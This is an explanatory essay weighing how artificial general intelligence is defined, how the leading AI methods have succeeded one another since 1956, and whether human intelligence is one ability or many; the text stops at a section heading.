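# Is artificial general intelligence likely in the foreseeable future, and must each human skill be engineered separately?

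## What is being asked, and what would count as artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive skills, such as reading, calculating, planning, guessing what someone else believes and learning an unfamiliar trade. A narrow system, such as a chess program, does one task or a small family of tasks. When AI research began in the 1950s, its declared aim was to build machines with intelligence comparable to ours. People have argued ever since about whether and when anyone will build one, and in the autumn of 2026 they also disagree about whether someone already has.

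OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there". His claim was softer than the headlines suggested. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

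Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that he does not expect it this decade. An older survey of experts, cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey put even odds of the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, at 2116.

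That 69-year gap shows how much can depend on wording. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he defines it as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app which then fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, and many sceptics could agree with that. The disagreement between Hassabis and Brockman is also largely about what AGI means. But definitions don't explain every dispute, since Marcus says he shares Hassabis's definition and the two still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

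### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every step. The definition is based on paid work, so a skill nobody pays for hardly counts, and "most" means a system could qualify even if it could not do a large minority of jobs. OpenAI's other wording in Constantin's report, "generally smarter than humans", is too vague to test. Days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", a remark that Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* sets beside Brockman's claim.

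Hassabis defines AGI by comparison with the human brain. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), he described it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities and said it should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks. At Davos in January 2026, in an exchange that Marcus transcribes, he said this includes the ability to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, as well as the bodily control of an elite athlete. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity.

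No human being would meet Hassabis's standard if it were taken literally, since nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic sprinter in one life. Hassabis reasons that brains of one basic design have produced all of these people, so a machine of the right design should have the same range of abilities. This reasoning is coherent, but the standard is much higher than matching any one person.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. They give ten points to each of ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories,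 retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A system that scores 100 is AGI; GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 57. They leave out physical skill and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by counting skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is competence at one kind of task, from the ability to acquire new skills. Chollet gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, which would have served for many other things too. A chess program may have no such capacity. Its engineers can make it as skilled as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so its skill is better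 evidence of their intelligence than of the program's. Success at a single task therefore doesn't prove intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range.

Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill over a stated scope of tasks, giving more credit when new situations differ more from those it has met. His measure sets no threshold for AGI, so a definition based on it must add that the machine should learn about as efficiently as a person does, over about as wide a scope. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a later dialogue on Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The doubt seems fair, since we do not usually call someone stupid who learns slowly and then reasons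 well.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up how general a system is with how good it is. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* treats these as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On that basis, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, disagrees for a reason close to Chollet's. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

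Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, shows what a complete claim would have to contain. Whoever calls a system *A* general must name a family of tasks, a distribution *μ* (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance *Π*, and a budget *B* of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. Generality is then the average performance over tasks *τ* that come from *μ*:

*G*(*A*; *B*) = E[*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*)]

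Majumdar also gives a stricter version, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction *δ* of tasks. A system that scores 1.0 on nine tasks in ten and 0.1 on the rest has an average of 0.91, but with *δ* at 5% its strict score is 0.1. Brockman, who said earlier in 2026 that AGI would still be "jagged", accepts something like the average, while Hassabis, who demands consistency, wants something like the strict score. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without these specifications is undefined rather than false. That conclusion does not rule out building a machine that meets a stated specification.

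### A system that passes exams and cannot learn a job

A system could pass the professional exams in law, medicine and accountancy, yet be no better at an unfamiliar office job after a month than on the first morning. Current systems are not far from this. Hassabis said in January 2026 that learning continuously "has not been cracked yet", in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new.

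| Definition | Yardstick | Is the exam-passer AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, done autonomously | Unsettled |
| Hassabis | Every cognitive capability humans have | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No, but it may score about 90% |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring skills | Probably not, and the exams count for little |

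The charter gives no clear answer because an employer might work around the weakness by writing the job down (the manual, old cases, the manager's preferences) and giving the system the whole file every morning. The system could then do some jobs, but not those that depend on things nobody has written down. Only evidence from actual workplaces can show which kind of job makes up "most" economically valuable work.

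Under Hassabis's definition, a system that passes exams but cannot learn a job would not count, because it lacks an ability humans have. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct the ten points they assign to storing long-term memories, which they test with requests such as recalling the name of a person met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that ability. If everything else were perfect, the system might still score 90 out of 100. Equal weighting makes the missing ability worth a tenth of the total, but an employer would probably give it more weight.

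For Chollet, the month in the office is more informative than the exam results, which may only reflect a large amount of training data. But the system might fail in the office either because it learns slowly or because it learns quickly and forgets everything by the next day. In the second case it is arguably an efficient learner on Chollet's scale, even though it is no use to the firm.

Aguilera Briones ran a comparable exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on psychological profile and skill acquisition. It was undecided under the economic definition because evidence that machines had replaced labour was lacking. The exercise used sources from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring without an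 independent check, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

Whether Brockman's own claim is true also depends on the definition. Under his company's charter, the question is open. Under Hassabis's definition, the claim is false if Hassabis is right about what is missing. Under Chollet's, the evidence is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the test Chollet proposed in 2019, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% when it could not. In its plain sense, artificial general intelligence means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive skills. This is closest to Hassabis's definition without its references to athletes and once-in-a-century geniuses.

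### Five claims that people run together

With the target fixed, "AGI is likely" still bundles several claims, and most pessimistic arguments attack only one or two of them.

1. AGI is possible in principle. Some program, on some machine, could match the human mind. Arguments from logic and philosophy that no program could do so are aimed here, and if one of them works the remaining claims fall too.
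2. A feasible search can find it. People must hit on the right program, or on a training method that produces it, with the effort they have. One objection is that the problem is intractable: solvable in principle, but with needs that grow too fast as the problem gets larger. Another is that the leading technology of AI keeps changing, so today's may be the wrong one. The objection that intelligence is a collection of skills, each in need of its own engineering, belongs here as well, because it multiplies the number of things to find.
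3. It is affordable. The opposing argument is that chips, electricity, data or money will run out first. Skill-by-skill engineering would make this worse.
4. Someone would pay for it. Against this stands the thought that buyers want cheap, reliable narrow systems and have little use for one machine that does everything.
5. It will come soon. All the arguments above count here in a weakened form, since an obstacle that costs thirty years leaves the possibility of AGI untouched. So does the outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. Marcus appeals to it when he complains, in R&D World's report, of a quarter century of promises that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

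The claims roughly build on one another, though a government might pay for a machine that no market wanted. Someone who gives a 90% chance to AGI being possible, and 90% to each later claim about search, cost and demand if the earlier ones hold, ends up with about 66% for all four, before considering any date. People on both sides skip steps. The existence of human brains is good evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2029. A flaw in today's language models may show that AGI needs another method without showing that nobody will find one. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in 2026 that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and that today's large models will be a key component of it.

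### How present systems get their skills

Whether the search is feasible depends heavily on how machines acquire skills. Most leading systems today are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values. The network receives an input and produces an output. An algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If training goes well, after enough repetitions the network gives good outputs for inputs it has never seen.

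A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it guesses the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that this task is special because guessing well requires both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show the model the right answer. Brockman says that better pre-training speeds up this stage, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes.

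An agent is a system, now usually a language model, that pursues a given goal in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file, observes the result, and chooses the next action. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. New information is held only in the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once, or in notes kept outside the model, so an agent can work in an office for a month and retain little of what it learned.

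Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers or a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap, repeatable and the same for everyone. Their well-known fault, described by Chollet, is that developers who optimise for one measure tend to take shortcuts in everything it leaves out.

### One method or many?

The second question is whether one learning method yields the many human skills, or whether engineers must design, supply data for and debug each skill separately. Chollet quotes a researcher named Friedberg, who in 1958 saw two ways to get a machine to translate, do imaginative mathematics or run an organisation. People could reduce these activities to a science so exact that they could spell out every step, or they could build a machine that manages without being told precisely how. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, came to picture the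 mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. Alan Turing had earlier compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet thinks both pictures are probably wrong about people.

A claim about how language relates to reasoning could be wrong about people but still right about machines. Musser notes that brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave their abilities in mathematics, chess and music intact, while Agüera y Arcas finds no such clean separation between language and reasoning in language models.

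Engineering a skill separately could mean giving it its own design, its own data or its own debugging. A language model uses one design and one pre-training task for law, poetry and programming, so separate design is not the main difficulty for such systems. Each skill may still need its own examples, reward signal and round of corrections. How much of this work is needed depends on transfer, meaning improvement at one task that comes from training on another. If transfer is strong, each new skill takes less work than the one before. Otherwise, the total effort grows in proportion to the number of skills, and human work keeps producing new ones.

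Whether each skill must be engineered separately affects the cost and timing of AGI, and also the kind of machine that results. Suppose engineers gave a machine every skill today's jobs require, engineering each one separately. The machine might have hardly any intelligence by Chollet's measure, but it would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, at least until the jobs changed and the engineers had to add the skills the new ones required.

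## How has the leading technology of AI changed, and what does that show about the route to AGI?

For roughly the first thirty years of AI, researchers mostly wrote skills into machines by hand. Since then they have moved step by step towards machines that learn, and at most of these steps some of them thought they had found the route to general intelligence. Sceptics infer that today's methods will disappoint too. How strong this inference is depends on why each earlier method lost its lead and how much of it survived.

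### Skills written by hand

The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built in 1956, proved theorems in mathematical logic. It represented statements as symbols, applied rules to derive one statement from another, and searched for a chain of steps that linked a theorem to the axioms. It used rules of thumb to avoid unpromising paths. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, chose an action to reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained.

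Proofs and chess are hard for people, so success at them suggested that machines would soon be able to do everything else. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist describes the attitude of the 1960s as the belief that if we can solve chess, we can do anything. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

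The search quickly became too large. If every position offers *b* choices, looking *d* steps ahead means examining *bᵈ* sequences. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten steps ahead means examining 35¹⁰ sequences, nearly three million billion. Rules of thumb reduced the number, but each kind of problem needed its own rules. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He singled out this "combinatorial explosion" and found that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised. Most British funding for AI then ended. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that human skill does not consist of following rules at all.

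Expert systems, which took the lead around 1980, relied less on search and more on knowledge. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down what he knew as hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for bacterial infections, chained such rules to recommend a drug based on symptoms and laboratory results. In a blind comparison in 1979, judges rated its advice on meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's specialists. Expert systems seemed feasible in medicine, engineering and finance, and in 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason and converse.

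But the programs made absurd mistakes just outside their speciality, because they lacked the everyday knowledge that no specialist thinks to mention. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply that knowledge. His team planned to type in common-sense facts one by one until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Three decades later Cyc held about a hundred times as many statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years, but it still had not begun to educate itself. Commercial expert systems had run into trouble long before that, as their rules became expensive to maintain. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a 2025 survey chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, cites the historian Thomas Haigh's view that the collapse of a hype bubble caused the "AI winter" of the late 1980s,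 when funding for the field disappeared. The chapter identifies several such cycles since 1956.

Expert systems and Cyc are the purest examples of engineering each skill separately. The hundredth rule took at least as much work to add as the first, and often more, because it could conflict with the other ninety-nine.

### Skills learned from data

Statistical learning let programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. Around 1990, researchers at IBM built a translation program from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. The program used these records to estimate how often each French word corresponded to each English one, then searched for the most probable English sentence, without a grammar written by a linguist. Similar methods became dominant in speech recognition and spam filtering. People still had to choose the features for each problem,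 which are the measurable properties the algorithm could weigh, and performance tended to level off when they ran out of good ones.

Hardly anyone presented spam filters as the route to general intelligence. In its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) recalls that many machine-learning researchers of this period avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" altogether, preferring to stress the statistical rigor of their work.

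Deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, removed the need to choose features. According to MIT Technology Review's profile of Geoffrey Hinton, people hailed the Perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, as a first step toward human-level intelligence, but by the 1980s the field had firmly decided that such networks were a dead end. Hinton kept working on them, and in 2012 he and two students won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. They used a deep network trained on more than a million labelled pictures with two graphics chips. Its early layers had learned to detect edges and colours, and later layers combined these into parts and objects.

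Seeing, hearing and playing Go now looked tractable for AI, and people began to forecast that it would soon replace workers. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Social scientists prepared for self-driving trucks to put large numbers of truck drivers out of work, but *AI Perception vs. Reality* notes that the trucks did not appear on schedule. Deep networks did become very good at particular tasks, but each network needed its own collection of labelled examples, and one that could spot a tumour could do nothing else.

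With large language models, developers no longer had to train a new network for every task. People describe almost every kind of work in writing, so a model trained to continue text can attempt a task from a written description, perhaps with two or three examples, as OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for agents as the path to AGI, quotes a DeepMind team's 2022 claim that scaling data, compute and parameters would produce an agent that could do many tasks and learn others with little extra data. By early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was saying that AGI might come as early as 2026, according to Fortune (2025). But fluent models still struggled with problems that took several steps. At the end of 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one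 internet to train on.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. They have since used the same procedure to train agents that use software over many steps. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that incremental advances and further scaling of such agents might be enough for AGI, but notes that other researchers think fundamentally new approaches are necessary. Progress with this training method has not yet stalled. However, the method works best where a program can check success, which excludes much human work, and it does not by itself give a system lasting memory of what happens after training.

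| Leading method | Took the lead about | Years in the lead | What people supplied for each new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and logic | 1956 | 24 | A formal description of the problem, and rules of thumb |
| Expert systems | 1980 | 10 | Hundreds or thousands of rules |
| Statistical learning | 1990 | 22 | Features and examples |
| Deep networks | 2012 | 8 | Labelled examples |
| Large language models | 2020 | 4 | A description in words, perhaps with a few examples |
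| Reasoning models and agents | 2024 | Still leading | Often only a description, but practice tasks and a way to score them during training |

The dates are rough, and a historian could shift most of them by a few years.

### The sceptical induction

The sceptics' argument from this history has three premises.

1. People who knew the field well took each leading method for the road to general intelligence.
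2. Each method fell short, and another replaced it.
3. The present method does not differ from the earlier ones in any way that is known to matter.

The present method will therefore probably fall short as well, and anyone who forecasts AGI by extending its recent progress is repeating Simon's mistake.

Simon and Minsky were not necessarily naive. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes a 2010 passage in which the philosopher David Chalmers argues that many of the failed predictions were not obviously unreasonable when people made them, so their failure should lower our confidence in reasonable-looking predictions today. It also includes Brooks's comparison with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and nobody detected until 2015, although Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967 and the key technologies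 were already on sale. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder still and will take hundreds of years. But his comparison depends heavily on the example he chose. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine in 1933, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that there had been booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that in each one people pointed mainly to demonstrations of things machines could not do before. He accepted that the demonstrations were impressive, but said people had been equally impressed in every boom, so being impressed is no sign that this boom is different. He said an experienced researcher could look at AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and list the simplifying assumptions that made its problem easy. He thought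 human-level AI was at least a century away.

Part of this has become less convincing since 2019. In the earlier booms, people saw a machine do one difficult thing and inferred that it would soon do everything. Now they can see one language model attempt law, poetry and programming, but they still have to infer that it will become reliable. That is a different inference, though it may also be wrong. Hanson also said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. Demis Hassabis, with his forecast of two to three years, is now such a researcher, although he also runs a company that benefits if people believe him.

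### What 475 researchers said about scaling

Sceptics often support the induction with a poll that AAAI held for its 2025 report. In that poll, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and more than half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on hype and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. The survey mainly shows what academics with an interest in the subject thought around the start of 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old.

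The question gives no date and does not separate people who think AGI is impossible from people who think it needs one more idea. Hassabis, who is waiting for another breakthrough or two, could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI before 2030. "Current approaches" is also vague, because someone who answered in early 2025 might have counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as either more scaling or a new approach. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

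Press reports overstated the result. Fortune presented it as support for the view that scaling language models will not be enough, although the question covered every current approach. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. That is closer to another question in the poll, about how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, in the tradition of the Logic Theorist. In answer to that question, 61.8% said at least half. "Half" is hard to interpret for an agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the output, since the program is as symbolic as the Logic Theorist.

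O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters, because they think such surveys hide the uncertainty that is normal in science. They praise AAAI for asking researchers to reflect on their own field instead. But the question about scaling still requires a forecast, so the objection applies to it too.

### LeCun's and Chollet's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep networks, is the best-known critic of language models within the field. He argues that they have no model of how the world behaves, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan, as summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers.

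In talks from 2023 he added an argument about errors. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off the path to any correct one, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1%, this is 37% after 100 tokens and below 1% after 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and the model can't recover from one. The second assumption is weaker for reasoning models, because they often go back and correct mistakes in their working. They produce correct answers after many thousands of tokens, so either *e* is tiny for them or recovery is common.

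LeCun proposes a different kind of network, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. In training on video, for example, one part of the system turns the visible portion of a scene into an abstract summary, and another part predicts the summary of the hidden or future portion. Because the system doesn't have to predict individual pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, and concentrate on what matters, such as where a ball will land. To plan, it would try out possible actions in this internal model and choose those with the best predicted outcome. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this approach in his own company. He still considers AGI achievable. Sarma and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with some chance of it taking much longer.

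François Chollet's objection follows from his distinction between skill and the ability to acquire skill. In his account, a language model absorbs an enormous number of small procedures from text and answers a question by retrieving and applying one that fits. More training adds procedures, so scores rise, but the model still fails when a problem requires a procedure that nobody has written down. Chollet would have the machine write a new program for each unfamiliar problem by searching through combinations of simple operations, with a neural network guiding the search. This returns to the search method of 1956, but with the neural network replacing hand-made rules of thumb.

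Chollet changed his mind on one point in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his test of unfamiliar puzzles. He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models never had. He suspected that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a version of his own proposal that used sentences instead of code. Supporters of scaling can answer that o3 is still a language model with further training. Both descriptions are fair, but 2024 counts as another replacement in the induction under Chollet's, and as evidence that the existing method had further to go under theirs.

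The critics agree much more about what is wrong than about how to fix it. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system cannot learn to act by passively watching video, an objection that would apply to LeCun's networks if they only watched. Most respondents to AAAI's question on reasoning want symbolic methods. The number of proposals makes it more plausible that something is missing, but at most one or two of them can be the missing ingredient, so it doesn't show what to build.

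### Does the induction hold?

Statistical learning led the field without being seen as the route to general intelligence. Leading methods have also been only partly replaced, since many survive as parts of newer systems. AlphaGo combined deep networks with tree search. An AI agent in 2026 is a deep network pre-trained on text and trained further by reward, and it may write formal code and call a search program as it works. Each of these parts either led the field at some time or descends from something that did. Hand-written rule bases come closest to a dead end, but even they are still used in tax software. If this pattern continues, language models will most likely become a component of some other system, as Hassabis expects.

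The run of failures is also less surprising than it looks, because people who are still searching for something have only failures behind them, however close they are. The number of failures is informative, but it depends on how one counts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, the next attempt after *n* failures and no successes has a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of succeeding. Counting the five superseded methods in the table gives the present one a chance of 1 in 7. If everything before 1990 counts as one method, hand-coding, and everything since 2012 as another, deep learning, there are only two failures and the chance is 1 in 4. The rule also treats the methods as separate attempts with the same unknown chance of success, although each generation of researchers kept what worked. I would not put much weight on either figure, but neither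 is close to zero.

Sceptics have made failed forecasts too. The experts who dismissed neural networks in the 1980s were wrong. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study of AI, suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end, but ChatGPT, which is based on deep learning, appeared the following year.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees progress in a single direction in what sceptics consider a string of failures. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a task into their machines, which helps only for a while, and that search and learning, general methods that can use more computing power, then do far better. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat those that relied on human chess knowledge. Statistical speech recognisers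 beat those built on phonetics, and deep networks made hand-chosen visual features obsolete. The last column of the table fits this view, since what people must supply for each new skill has shrunk from thousands of rules to a sentence or two.

Sutton's examples show that one general method works for many skills, but not that one machine can have many skills, because the chess program, the Go program and the speech recogniser were separate systems. Language models are the first strong evidence that one machine can. Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that human ingenuity had merely moved into designing networks and preparing data. AI100 makes a similar point, using the example that language and vision have different network designs, the transformer and the convolutional network. That example is weaker now that transformers also do well at vision. Reinforcement learning is a better example, because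 people often have to build separate practice tasks and scoring rules for each kind of work.

Someone can accept the bitter lesson without believing that language models are the route to AGI. Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they are the wrong place to start, because they imitate human writing instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

### How long a change of method takes

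Even if AGI needs another method, the delay might be short. The five completed periods in the table lasted between 4 and 24 years, with an average of about 14. Counting from 2024, the next method would take the lead around 2038 if the current period is of average length, in 2028 if it matches the shortest, and in 2048 if it matches the longest. Two more changes at the average pace would take until about 2051. Researchers would then still need time to develop the new method.

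The time between leading methods has been shortest recently, but the recent methods are also the most similar. The move from language models to reasoning models kept the network and changed the training, whereas the move from hand-written rules to deep networks changed almost everything and took about three decades. LeCun's proposal is a change of intermediate size, since it keeps deep networks but changes what they predict.

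If the current method stalls, its successor may already exist in some neglected paper. The algorithm that trains deep networks was well known by 1986, but the data and chips it needed were not available until 2012. The transformer, which dates from 2017, took only three years to become the leading method. There is also far more money to develop a new method than there used to be. Sarma and colleagues put the AI spending of the largest technology firms at over $300 billion a year, which no earlier boom approached.

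But most of that money goes to the present method. Chollet complained in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on hype, 74% agreed that hype was steering research. If they are right, a large budget speeds up the search for a successor less than one might expect from its size. Hassabis forecasts AGI within two to three years, with one or two breakthroughs still to come. For that to happen, the next change would have to arrive about as fast as the fastest one so far and need very little development afterwards.

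## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

Human beings are the only known example of general intelligence, so people who disagree about whether each skill must be engineered separately look to the human mind for support. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether our thinking relies mostly on one powerful mechanism or on many separate ones, and each side has good evidence.

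### A mind of many parts

Marvin Minsky gave his fullest account of the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a child building a tower of blocks. A process he called Builder switches on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to processes that only close a hand. None of these processes contains the concept of a tower. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from the great variety of such processes and that no single principle explains it. His book mainly illustrates this idea and does less to test it.

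The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a narrower claim in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules each handle one kind of input, work quickly and automatically, and cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are his best evidence. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards, even after you have measured them. Fodor thought that perception and the understanding of speech work this way but that reasoning does not, because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. He therefore saw the mind as a set of modules plus a general ability to reason, which he thought science barely understood.

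Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued that the middle is made of modules too. In their view, often called massive modularity, we evolved separate reasoning circuits for problems our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as choosing food, finding a mate and keeping track of favours. They argue that a completely general learner could not tell which of the countless features of its experience mattered. It would also lack a single standard of success, since a good choice of food and a good choice of ally have little in common.

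Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. In another version, the cards stand for drinkers, the rule is that beer drinkers must be of legal age, and the faces read beer, cola, 22 and 16. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three quarters of students correctly chose the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, while almost none solved an abstract version. Cosmides inferred that people have a special circuit for catching cheats. In 1995, however, Dan Sperber and two colleagues got high success rates with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making it more obvious what would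 break the rule. The experiments clearly show that human reasoning depends on content, but they are much weaker evidence that evolution built a module for each kind of content.

Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that most tools are specific, and that most of the total value of tools comes from specific ones. He thinks this holds for what people learn at school and at work, what firms know, and the advantages one nation has over another. He expects intelligence, too, to be a large collection of tools, each useful for several things but not for everything. He suspects that people who expect intelligence to have a simple core are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume he was better than the rest of us in about five ways rather than 100,000.

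Hanson applies this to engineering. After nine years in AI research, he wrote in a 2008 blog post, collected in *Our Future*, that AI mostly needs "lots and lots of little innovations". The computer doesn't fit his analogy well, because it is a single general tool that replaced many special ones, such as slide rules and mechanical calculators. But people still had to write separate software for almost everything it does, which is roughly what Hanson would have predicted.

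### Old skills and the complexity brake

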